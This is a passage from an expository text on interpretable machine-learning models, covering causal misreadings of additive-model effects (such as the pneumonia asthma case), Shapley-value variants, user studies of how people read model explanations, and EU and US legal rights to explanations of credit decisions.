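A regression of y on c alone gives the total effect of c, which is 3. No single regression gives both total effects here, because the model must include x to estimate the effect of x but leave x out to estimate the total effect of c. Dropping c instead would bias the estimate for x, raising it to 2.5 if c and the noise in x had the same variance.

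The model's prediction likewise rises by 1 if only the entry for c goes up by 1, but by 3 if c itself goes up by 1. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) object that interventional SHAP can represent only direct effects, so a root cause that works mainly through other inputs gets too little credit. Their version uses a causal diagram to include the indirect effects.

Westreich and Greenland's example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking affect both infection and stroke, and age also affects smoking, so the regression includes all three variables. If the paper's causal diagram is right, the coefficient for HIV is a total effect. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any harm that smoking does by making infection more likely, and the one for age leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

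Suppose also that something unmeasured, U, affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks the path through U. But the smoking coefficient now mixes the effect of smoking with that of U. The age coefficient is also wrong, because smoking is a collider, a common effect of age and U, and comparing people with the same smoking habits creates an association between age and U. If youth makes smoking less likely and U makes it more likely, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to have U.

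Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the effect the study set out to estimate, or fitting a separate model for each effect. They also allow researchers to report direct effects if they label them as direct and have measured the necessary confounders. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, advises against interpreting the coefficients of confounders. That seems too strict when the causal diagram supports a direct effect, which other researchers may need. A tutorial from the causal-diagram tool DAGitty, also called *The Table 2 Fallacy*, concludes that a reader can usually interpret at most one coefficient per regression as a total effect. An experiment that assigns two treatments independently at random is an exception, because neither treatment affects who gets the other.

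Readers can make the same mistake with a page of GAM curves as with a table of coefficients. The curves share a vertical scale and describe the model equally well, but the variables they represent may be causally related to the outcome in different ways.

### Asthma and the risk of death from pneumonia

The best-known case of a causally misleading effect in an additive model comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). It began with a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

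A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average.

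The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network would recommend sending them home. They therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

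Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma effect appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

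The asthma term explained part of each prediction exactly and correctly described a pattern in the records. It may have been close to the total effect of asthma at those hospitals, since asthma led to intensive care and the care saved lives. But to decide whom to treat at home, the project needed to know how asthmatics would do without that care. Suppose 5% of them die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. If every asthmatic in the records went to intensive care, the data contain only the 5%, and no curve or adjustment can recover the 25%.

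Whether the term is an error thus depends on the decision the model is used for. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get.

The asthma term was useful because doctors could see it and knew enough to reject it. It was also easy to repair. Each term in the model averages zero over the training data, so an analyst can delete one without shifting the average risk score. Deleting the asthma term makes asthma neutral in the model, which still understates the danger. Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the analyst has to use medical knowledge to decide how high to draw it, because the records don't contain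 that information.

This kind of check finds only errors that surprise somebody, so a causally wrong curve that matches a doctor's expectations will pass. Readers can also invent explanations for a curve too easily. When the model showed a small jump in risk at age 67, Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement at around 65 might have changed people's activity, insurance or access to care. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the curve gives no evidence for it over any other. They write of a second model, for hospital readmissions, that "The model is not causal" and that experts have to infer the causes.

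### Two cultures and two meanings of "explanatory"

Statisticians were debating what a fitted model reveals long before anyone called such models explainable AI. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided the profession into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assume that the data come from a process of known form, such as a linear regression, and estimate its coefficients. The rest treat the process as unknown and judge an algorithm by how well it predicts.

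Breiman complained that the first group forgot that their conclusions "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". One study regressed the salaries of university staff on gender and measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether the data could answer the question or whether a linear model was suitable.

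Breiman proposed seeking accuracy first and extracting information afterwards. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, and it identified two important variables that the regression had missed. Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. But in the pneumonia data, a model that treated asthma as a danger would predict the recorded deaths less accurately, even though it would be a safer guide to which patients to admit.

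David Cox and Bradley Efron raised this issue in their published replies to Breiman. Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-rays by 10%. Efron wrote that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. Judea Pearl argues in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that neither of Breiman's cultures is causal. He sees them as two styles of description, one readable and the other not, although the readable one could at least be interpreted causally. Answering questions about interventions requires experiments or causal assumptions in either style.

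Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, divides statistical modelling by purpose. In her terms, explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal theories, predictive modelling aims to forecast new cases, and descriptive modelling summarises the associations in the data. The same regression can serve any of these purposes. Shmueli observes that social scientists who test causal theories almost always use ordinary regressions on observational data, and justify this by saying that "the theory itself provides the causality".

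The purpose affects which model is best. For a new case, the expected squared error is

Var(Y) + bias² + variance of the estimate

A researcher testing a theory tries to minimise bias, while a forecaster tries to minimise total prediction error and may do better with a model known to be wrong. For example, leaving out a weak but real cause adds a little bias but can reduce variance by more when data are scarce.

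By Shmueli's definitions, most models in the explainable AI literature are predictive, with some description added. They are "explainable" because people can see how they work, but not "explanatory", because nobody built them to test a causal theory. A social scientist used to regression tables could easily confuse the two words and read the asthma curve as a finding about asthma.

### Shapley values with causal context

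Some researchers want to put causal knowledge into the effects themselves. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, start from a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

Carbohydrates are in grams, and diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. With the noise Martin and Haufe assume, a patient with a glucose reading of 125 almost certainly has diabetes if she ate nothing, and almost certainly doesn't if she ate 100 grams, because the breakfast accounts for the reading. Observational Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective. Breakfast is a suppressor, and Martin and Haufe attribute the problem to glucose being a collider between breakfast and diabetes.

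Their causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley) values keep the weights of the ordinary Shapley formula but change what it averages:

E[y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)]

The method still observes input j, but it treats the other inputs in S as if somebody had set them. Setting a patient's glucose by intervention cuts its links with both breakfast and diabetes, so no false association arises between the two. The method gives carbohydrates a value of zero, while glucose keeps its importance.

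Martin and Haufe's second example uses simulated data on body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar. A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, but the observational Shapley values give it a negative effect. This happens because, among patients with the same blood sugar, a high BMI is another possible reason for a high reading, which makes diabetes less likely. The cc-Shapley values give BMI a positive effect. In this case they equal the plain association between BMI and diabetes, ignoring the blood tests, and the causal diagram shows that this simplest calculation is the right one.

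Despite the name, a cc-Shapley value is not a causal effect. High glucose gets a positive value although diabetes causes it in this model. If the clinic recorded both smoking and lighters, patients with lighters would still get values 3 points higher than other patients, half of the 6-point association. Martin and Haufe accept this because they want to measure relevance. Do-Shapley, a stricter method, also intervenes on input j. It gives breakfast and glucose no importance for diabetes because neither causes it.

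The method improves on looking at each input by itself, because it can also give importance to inputs that are informative only together, such as two signals whose signs have to match.

The method requires the analyst to know the causal diagram and assume that there are no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe admit that the diagram often requires expert knowledge and that the assumption is usually an oversimplification. The method also fits two models for every input and every set of other inputs, so it becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The values it produces generally don't add up to the prediction.

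In one test on 3,000 simulated linear systems, an algorithm inferred the diagrams from the data, and cc-Shapley removed the false associations. But the systems had no hidden causes, and their type of noise suited the algorithm. If the diagram is wrong, the correction can disappear. For example, if an analyst wrongly believed that breakfast and high glucose both cause diabetes, cc-Shapley would return the ordinary Shapley values, and a large breakfast would again look protective.

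## Whether people can use effect estimates

An effect estimate can be exact, and even causal, without helping a reader who misunderstands it. Understanding depends partly on the reader, so experiments on people are a natural way to test whether estimates help. When a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, readers first have to make sense of log-odds.

Suppose the clinic switches to a logistic regression in which smoking has a coefficient of 1. Smoking then adds 1 to a patient's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. For a patient whose risk would be 5% without smoking, the odds rise from 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 to 0.143, and the risk rises to 0.143/1.143 = 12.5%. For a patient whose risk would be 50% without smoking, the risk rises to 73%, as in the earlier example. The same coefficient therefore adds 7.5 percentage points for the first patient and 23 for the second.

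Medical papers often report the 2.72 as an odds ratio. A reader who takes it to mean "2.7 times the risk" will be nearly right about the first patient, whose risk rises by a factor of 2.5, but badly wrong about the second, whose risk less than doubles.

### Modelling experts and logistic regression

In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested whether specialists can do this conversion. They sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Each of six scenarios gave the coefficients of two models with two inputs, and both models' predictions for one case. Participants had to say whether each prediction would rise or fall when one input changed, and by how much, choosing from four sizes between 0.05 and 0.3 or "don't know".

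One model was a logistic regression. The other was its linearised version, which replaces the S-shaped curve between log-odds and probability with a straight line:

probability = 0.5 + log-odds / 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

Of all functions made of three straight pieces, this one fits the S-shaped curve best, as measured by squared error. A coefficient of 1 now adds about 19 percentage points for everyone, unless the line has reached 0 or 1. For three patients, the two models give these risks:

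| Logistic, without smoking | Logistic, with smoking | Linearised, without smoking | Linearised, with smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0% | 13% |
| 25% | 48% | 29% | 48% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 69% |

Participants were slightly better at judging the direction of a change with the linearised model, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A small gap is expected because the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in both models. For the size of the change, the gap was 23 to 50 points. Most answers about size were right with the linearised model, but only a few were right with the logistic model, where "don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers. Even so, only 13 participants called the linearised model easier to use. One preferred the logistic model, and the largest group chose neither.

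The test was harder than ordinary practice because nobody told the participants what kind of models they were looking at. A person who knows a model is a logistic regression can work out its predictions with a calculator, but a bank that publishes its coefficients can't expect many customers to do that.

Linearising three kinds of model reduced their accuracy only slightly when Dervovic and colleagues tested them on data about loans and bankruptcies. The AUC fell by 0.003 or less, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates grew by about 0.005. However, a linearised model turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. On data from the lender Lending Club, about 80% of the predictions from two linearised additive models were exactly 0 or 1, and such predictions would be useless to anyone who sets interest rates by risk.

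The clinic could avoid this problem by keeping the logistic regression and telling each patient how much smoking changes her own probability. That answers her question, though the number no longer applies to other patients.

### Spotting a model's mistakes

Effect estimates should be easier to use in a linear regression of prices, which has no log-odds to convert. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from an online work platform. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a regression. In the first experiment, some had a model with two inputs, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others had a model with eight inputs. About half of each group saw the coefficients, and the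 rest saw only the predictions. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for all ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two coefficients guessed the predictions best. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who saw the coefficients also made initial price estimates that were closer to the model's predictions before seeing them, probably because they had learned the coefficients. These results are good evidence that people can understand a small linear model, whatever Salih and Wang say about regression in general. But people who saw eight coefficients guessed worse than people who saw none.

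Participants who saw the model's two coefficients didn't make better estimates, and they followed the model no more closely than people given an eight-input model with hidden coefficients. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's price instead of adjusting it.

The last two apartments were included to test whether people would notice the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without allowing for the odd combination. A sensible buyer would go well below the model's price, but people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to it than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

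In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm returned, except among those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distract people from the apartment itself. They suggest asking users for their own estimate first and hiding a model's details until someone asks for them.

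The researchers learned much more than the participants from the same coefficients. They saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, worked out where this would cause errors, and used that to choose the trap apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants had little reason to look for a flaw, and in the first two experiments they earned a flat $2.50 however well they did. The results are therefore a better guide to how casual users behave than to what an auditor could find.

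### Data scientists, curves and heat maps

Data scientists have a professional reason to look for flaws. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six of them about common problems in their work. They then planted some of these problems in a dataset about incomes and watched 11 data scientists explore a model of it. Six of the 11 had the curves of an EBM, and the other five had SHAP plots of a black-box model with similar accuracy. Nori and Caruana, who helped to develop the EBM, took part in the research, so the study is unlikely to have been meant to discredit the model.

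| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data date from 1994 and may not fit today's incomes | 10 of 11 |
| A tenth of the high earners have a false age of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs contain the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| The bands for weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

The false ages made predictions jump at 38. A curve should reveal this kind of oddity, yet seven of the 11 missed it. The counts combine both tools, so they don't show whether the EBM's curves worked better than SHAP.

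Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few of the people they studied could accurately describe what the displays showed, although everyone in the observed group had received a tutorial. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available. Many leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, or when the researchers had replaced its explanations with nonsense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

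This is consistent with the pneumonia case, where doctors knew enough to reject the model's asthma term. The data scientists had to find errors that specialist knowledge would not have helped them spot.

Two studies from 2026 tested how well people read such displays, though neither tested the curves of an ordinary GAM. One appears in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, whose models give an input separate curves under different conditions. Twenty-five volunteers answered two multiple-choice questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bike rentals, once using separate curves for working days and days off, and once using the curve and heat maps of a GA²M. They got 54% right with the separate curves and 34% with the heat maps. On the question of how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals,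 ten people were right with the curves and three with the heat maps.

The test favoured the curves, because participants used them first and had practised on five easier questions. Its designers also had an interest in the result. The low score for heat maps is still striking, because GA²M is promoted partly on the grounds that people can read them. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert did better than the other 12 with the curves (65% against 42%) but not with heat maps (31% against 38%).

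The other study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP plots for a model of the *Titanic* data. On ten questions, novices scored 81% and experts 74%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The novices looked carefully at every plot, while the experts skimmed and picked out what they wanted. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices' approach helped their recall but put them at risk of relying too much on SHAP.

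The two studies reached different conclusions about how well people read effects overall, probably because their questions and displays were so different. Like the earlier work, both found that expertise doesn't guarantee that people read effects correctly.

A curve's appearance may also affect whether people can use it. *BAM* says that jagged curves make additive models unreadable, but doesn't test this on users. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) compares properties such as a curve's length with the mental effort people report, but acknowledges that effort is only one part of interpretability.

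Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable models with black boxes in public policy in *It's Just Not That Simple*, and their results give little support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which fits Rudin's view, but they also found that the interpretable models were no more explainable than the black boxes. This finding concerns what people could do with the models. It doesn't contradict Rudin's point that an interpretable model's effects are faithful, because a perfectly accurate explanation can still fail to help the person who reads it.

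### Questions that are hard to answer from the curves

A reader who reads every curve correctly may still be unable to answer a simple question about the model. Suppose the clinic returns to its original formula but adds 7 points for high blood pressure and 5 for a family history of the disease. It still calls in everyone who scores above 48, and its youngest patients are 18. A 60-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and a family history scores 70, and she asks which facts about her are enough to guarantee that she is called in.

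One correct answer is her smoking, blood pressure and family history together, since even an 18-year-old with all three scores 49. None of the three can be left out. But her age is enough by itself, because a 60-year-old with none of the other risk factors scores 50. To be sure of finding the shortest answer, the clinic can proceed like this:

1. For each input, find the value that would lower her score the most. Age could take off 21 points, smoking 8, blood pressure 7 and family history 5.
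2. Work out her margin, which is 70 − 48 = 22 points.
3. Starting with the smallest reduction, let the inputs take their worst values one after another, as long as the total stays below the margin. Family history, blood pressure and smoking take off 20 points. Adding age would make it 41, so age has to stay fixed.

*Additive Models Explained* shows that this kind of procedure finds a smallest sufficient set for any GAM without interactions, provided a computer can find the lowest and highest points of each curve. Whether it can do so quickly depends on the inputs and on what the curves are made of. The same is true of several other questions:

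| Question | Any curves, short lists of input values | Smooth curves, continuous inputs | Neural networks or trees, continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which smallest set of inputs guarantees the decision? | Quick | Quick | Intractable |
| What is the smallest number of inputs that could reverse it? | Quick | Quick | Intractable |
| What are the SHAP values of the score? | Quick | Quick | Intractable |
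| What are the SHAP values of the decision? | Intractable | Intractable | Intractable |
| Can this input ever change a decision? | Intractable | Quick | Intractable |

The last question is hard to answer even for a checklist of points. At the clinic, family history changes the decision only for patients whose other points total more than 43 but no more than 48. With dozens of yes-or-no items, each worth a different number of points, checking whether any combination falls in such a narrow range is like looking for coins that add up to a particular sum. If the curves are smooth and the inputs are continuous, the other inputs can bring the score as close to the threshold as one likes. An input is then irrelevant only if its curve is zero everywhere, which is easy to check.

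These are worst cases, and they matter less for EBMs than the table suggests. A curve made of ordinary tree splits is flat between splits, so a computer can find its lowest point by checking each flat section. *Additive Models Explained* recommends sorting continuous inputs into bins for this reason. Rounding the model's coefficients can also make a decision's SHAP values manageable to compute when each input has few possible values.

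Additivity makes some questions easier to answer but not others. Finding a smallest set of inputs that is sufficient for a decision is harder for an ordinary neural network than for a neural additive model. But with continuous inputs, finding the fewest inputs that could reverse a decision is in the same complexity class for both.

A neural network's curve has no list of steps to check. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, a follow-up by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), uses a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output never falls below a given level over a range of inputs. The method calculates upper and lower bounds on the lowest point of each input's curve, then tightens them until it can rank the inputs by how much they could change the prediction. It then searches the ranking for the smallest sufficient set. The guarantee holds only when the other inputs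 stay within a limited distance of the person's actual values, so it is narrower than the one in the clinic's example.

They compared the method with a standard one that drops inputs in a fixed order, which can produce a longer explanation, as with the three risk factors above. On breast cancer data, the average explanation shrank from about 16 inputs to 4, and the average time fell from over ten minutes to 36 seconds. On FICO's loan data, explanations shrank from between 9 and 16 inputs to about 6, but took longer to find, at over five minutes each.

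Bassan and colleagues also tried a shortcut that resembles what people do with a graph. They checked 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve instead of proving where it was lowest. This took about seven seconds on the FICO data and gave shorter explanations, but only 25% of them passed verification, and only 31% did on another credit dataset. The sampled points had presumably missed narrow dips in the curves. A smallest set leaves little margin for error, so even a slight miss could break the guarantee.

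Few real applicants may fall into such a dip, so a sampled answer could still be right for nearly everyone, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that the question requires. Agarwal and colleagues described the graphs of a neural additive model as an exact description of how it computes a prediction. That is true of the networks behind the graphs, but a graph drawn from 1,000 points can leave out values that would change the decision about an applicant.

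## What law and regulators count as AI and as an explanation

Applicants turned down by a lender often have a legal right to some account of the decision. In the European Union, one such right exists only if the lender's model counts as AI, so it matters whether a regression counts. Other rights, in Europe and the United States, apply whatever kind of model the lender uses.

### Whether a regression is AI in European law

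The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, adds that AI systems can derive models from data and that the definition should not cover systems that follow rules defined only by people. On this wording, the Act would cover a credit scorecard whose points came from a regression on past loans, but not one whose points an expert chose by hand.

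The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* make it less clear whether a regression model counts as AI. The Commission published a draft in February 2025 and adopted the guidelines in July. Paragraph 42 excludes from the definition systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this.

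Readers disagree about how much this excludes. When the draft appeared, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. The lawyers' blog Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), wrote more cautiously that regression "could fall out of scope", and complained that the examples had no obvious logic. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, disagrees with the broad reading. It argues that paragraph 42 covers regression only as a tool for optimisation, so a logistic regression that helps to decide who gets public benefits would still be AI.

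ICCL's reading fits the rest of the guidelines better. The Commission defines basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, but a regression learns its coefficients from data. The Commission also describes supervised learning as learning from examples with known answers and applying the result to new cases, as a logistic regression trained on past loans does. Paragraph 42 itself is muddled, since a regression is a model fitted using optimisation methods, not one of those methods.

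A separate exclusion, for systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can achieve, gives the broad reading some support. But the Commission's examples are all very crude, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and even the clinic's formula does more than that.

Whether a regression counts as an AI system also depends on its purpose. The Commission excludes systems intended solely for description, hypothesis testing or visualisation, so a regression in a medical paper is not an AI system, though the same equation might become one when a hospital uses it to score patients. The guidelines do not mention GAMs. If long use counts, there is a stronger case for excluding GAMs with smooth curves, which date from 1986, than for excluding EBMs, although people read both in the same way.

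The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The European Commission has said it will update the guidelines.

### The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person, whether or not the system counts as AI. It entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on these words is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

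A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For an additive scorecard, this amounts to the complete set of shape functions and her place on each. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

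The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending her "a complex mathematical formula" is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

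The judgment leaves open whether a simple formula would be enough of an explanation. A three-row table is hardly complex, and a person who knows her own data can follow it. But the judgment's words "actually applied" make it hard to defend an explanation from an unfaithful surrogate model. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it reported to the customer and the one it gave the phone operator.

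A company may have to explain a logistic regression even if it keeps the formula secret. If it claims that the formula is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule in such cases, and the Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a similar right for decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions humans make with the system's help, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Whether regression counts as AI matters most here. If it does not, an applicant refused by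 a loan officer who weighed a score from a logistic regression may have no right to an explanation under either law.

It is also uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, as Abreu Advogados explain in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which govern high-risk systems, now apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in another chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may still stand. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and an applicant cannot safely rely on Article 86 before those rules apply. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these are not yet law, according to White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

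### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender's reasons to accurately describe factors it actually scored and to include every principal one. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short.

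This right entitles applicants to an explanation of the score, not of the risk of default. The bureau gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit. If a lender's model gave points for not carrying a cigarette lighter, the lender would likewise have to disclose carrying one as a reason.

The bureau describes two methods for choosing the reasons from a scorecard, and accepts any other that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and pick the factors on which she falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In both, the difference on each factor is that factor's contribution to the applicant's score, measured relative to the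 average used.

### One refusal, worked through

Suppose a lender's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None 60, one 35, more than one 10 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under 30% 50, 30% to 70% 35, over 70% 15 |
| Time in current job | Under 2 years 20, 2 to 5 years 30, over 5 years 45 |

An applicant has made one late payment, uses 80% of her credit limit and has had the same job for six years. She scores 35 + 15 + 45 = 95, and the lender refuses her. With some plausible averages, the two methods give:

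| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 35 | 50 | −15 | 50 | −15 |
| Credit in use | 15 | 37 | −22 | 23 | −8 |
| Time in job | 45 | 33 | +12 | 30 | +15 |
| Total | 95 | 120 | −25 | 103 | −8 |

Her main problem is the amount of credit she uses if she is compared with all applicants, but the late payment if she is compared with people who just passed, many of whom also use a lot of credit. Regulation B allows either comparison, so two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully list her reasons in a different order, though it is safest to include both reasons in the notice.

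The differences from the average of all applicants are also the interventional SHAP values of her score. Observational SHAP values would be risky for a lender, because they can be non-zero for an input that the model ignores, and the lender's reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored.

She could have passed by changing either factor. With credit use between 30% and 70% she would have scored 115, and with no late payments 120. The likely position under each rule is:

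| What she receives | Regulation B | GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The points table | Not enough, because it doesn't pick out the principal reasons | Doubtful without an explanation of how it applies to her | Not enough, because it doesn't describe the score's role |
| Her contributions | Enough, and the names of the main negative factors would do | Probably enough, if in plain words with the baseline stated | Covers the main elements of the score but not its role |
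| One counterfactual | Not enough, because it could omit a principal reason | Possibly enough, if the national court agrees | Probably not enough by itself |

The European answers are less certain than the American ones. Under the GDPR, a lender would do well to provide both a short list of contributions, to show which data affected the result, and a counterfactual, to show what would have changed it. Both are easy to produce from an additive scorecard.

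### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

With a black-box model, it is hard to know whether the reasons given are accurate. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, stated that lenders had the same duty to give reasons whatever technology they used. A lender could not use a model so complicated that the lender was unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

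The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample forms for refusals. It announced in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) that it would not enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents while it reviewed them, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". Lenders must still give reasons for refusals, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. But lenders with complex models no longer have the bureau's statement of how the duty applies to them, and they face less risk of enforcement.

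*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October 2026 over the bureau's changes to Regulation B itself, which removed or narrowed three long-standing protections.

From January 2027, Colorado will instead require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). If a bank uses AI to deny a loan, it must show the customer all the data the AI used and offer a way to correct mistakes. The refused applicant could spot a wrong entry in that data, but she could not learn from it that her credit use lowered her score more than the late payment did.

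### The legal case for interpretable models

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that lawmakers who demand explainable AI are asking for the wrong thing. They use "explainable AI" in Rudin's narrow sense. Post-hoc explanations, they write, are neither unique nor sincere, because they may not give the reasons that produced the decision. People therefore can't rely on them to plan their next steps, learn the real reasons, or judge whether anyone deserves blame. Babic and Cohen recommend interpretable models instead, which they describe as simple and usually additive, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees.

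Their complaint about sincerity doesn't apply to the scorecard, because its points produced the refusal. Their complaint about uniqueness still partly applies, because the two lawful methods gave different main reasons for the refusal. However, anyone with the points table and the averages can see why the reasons differed.

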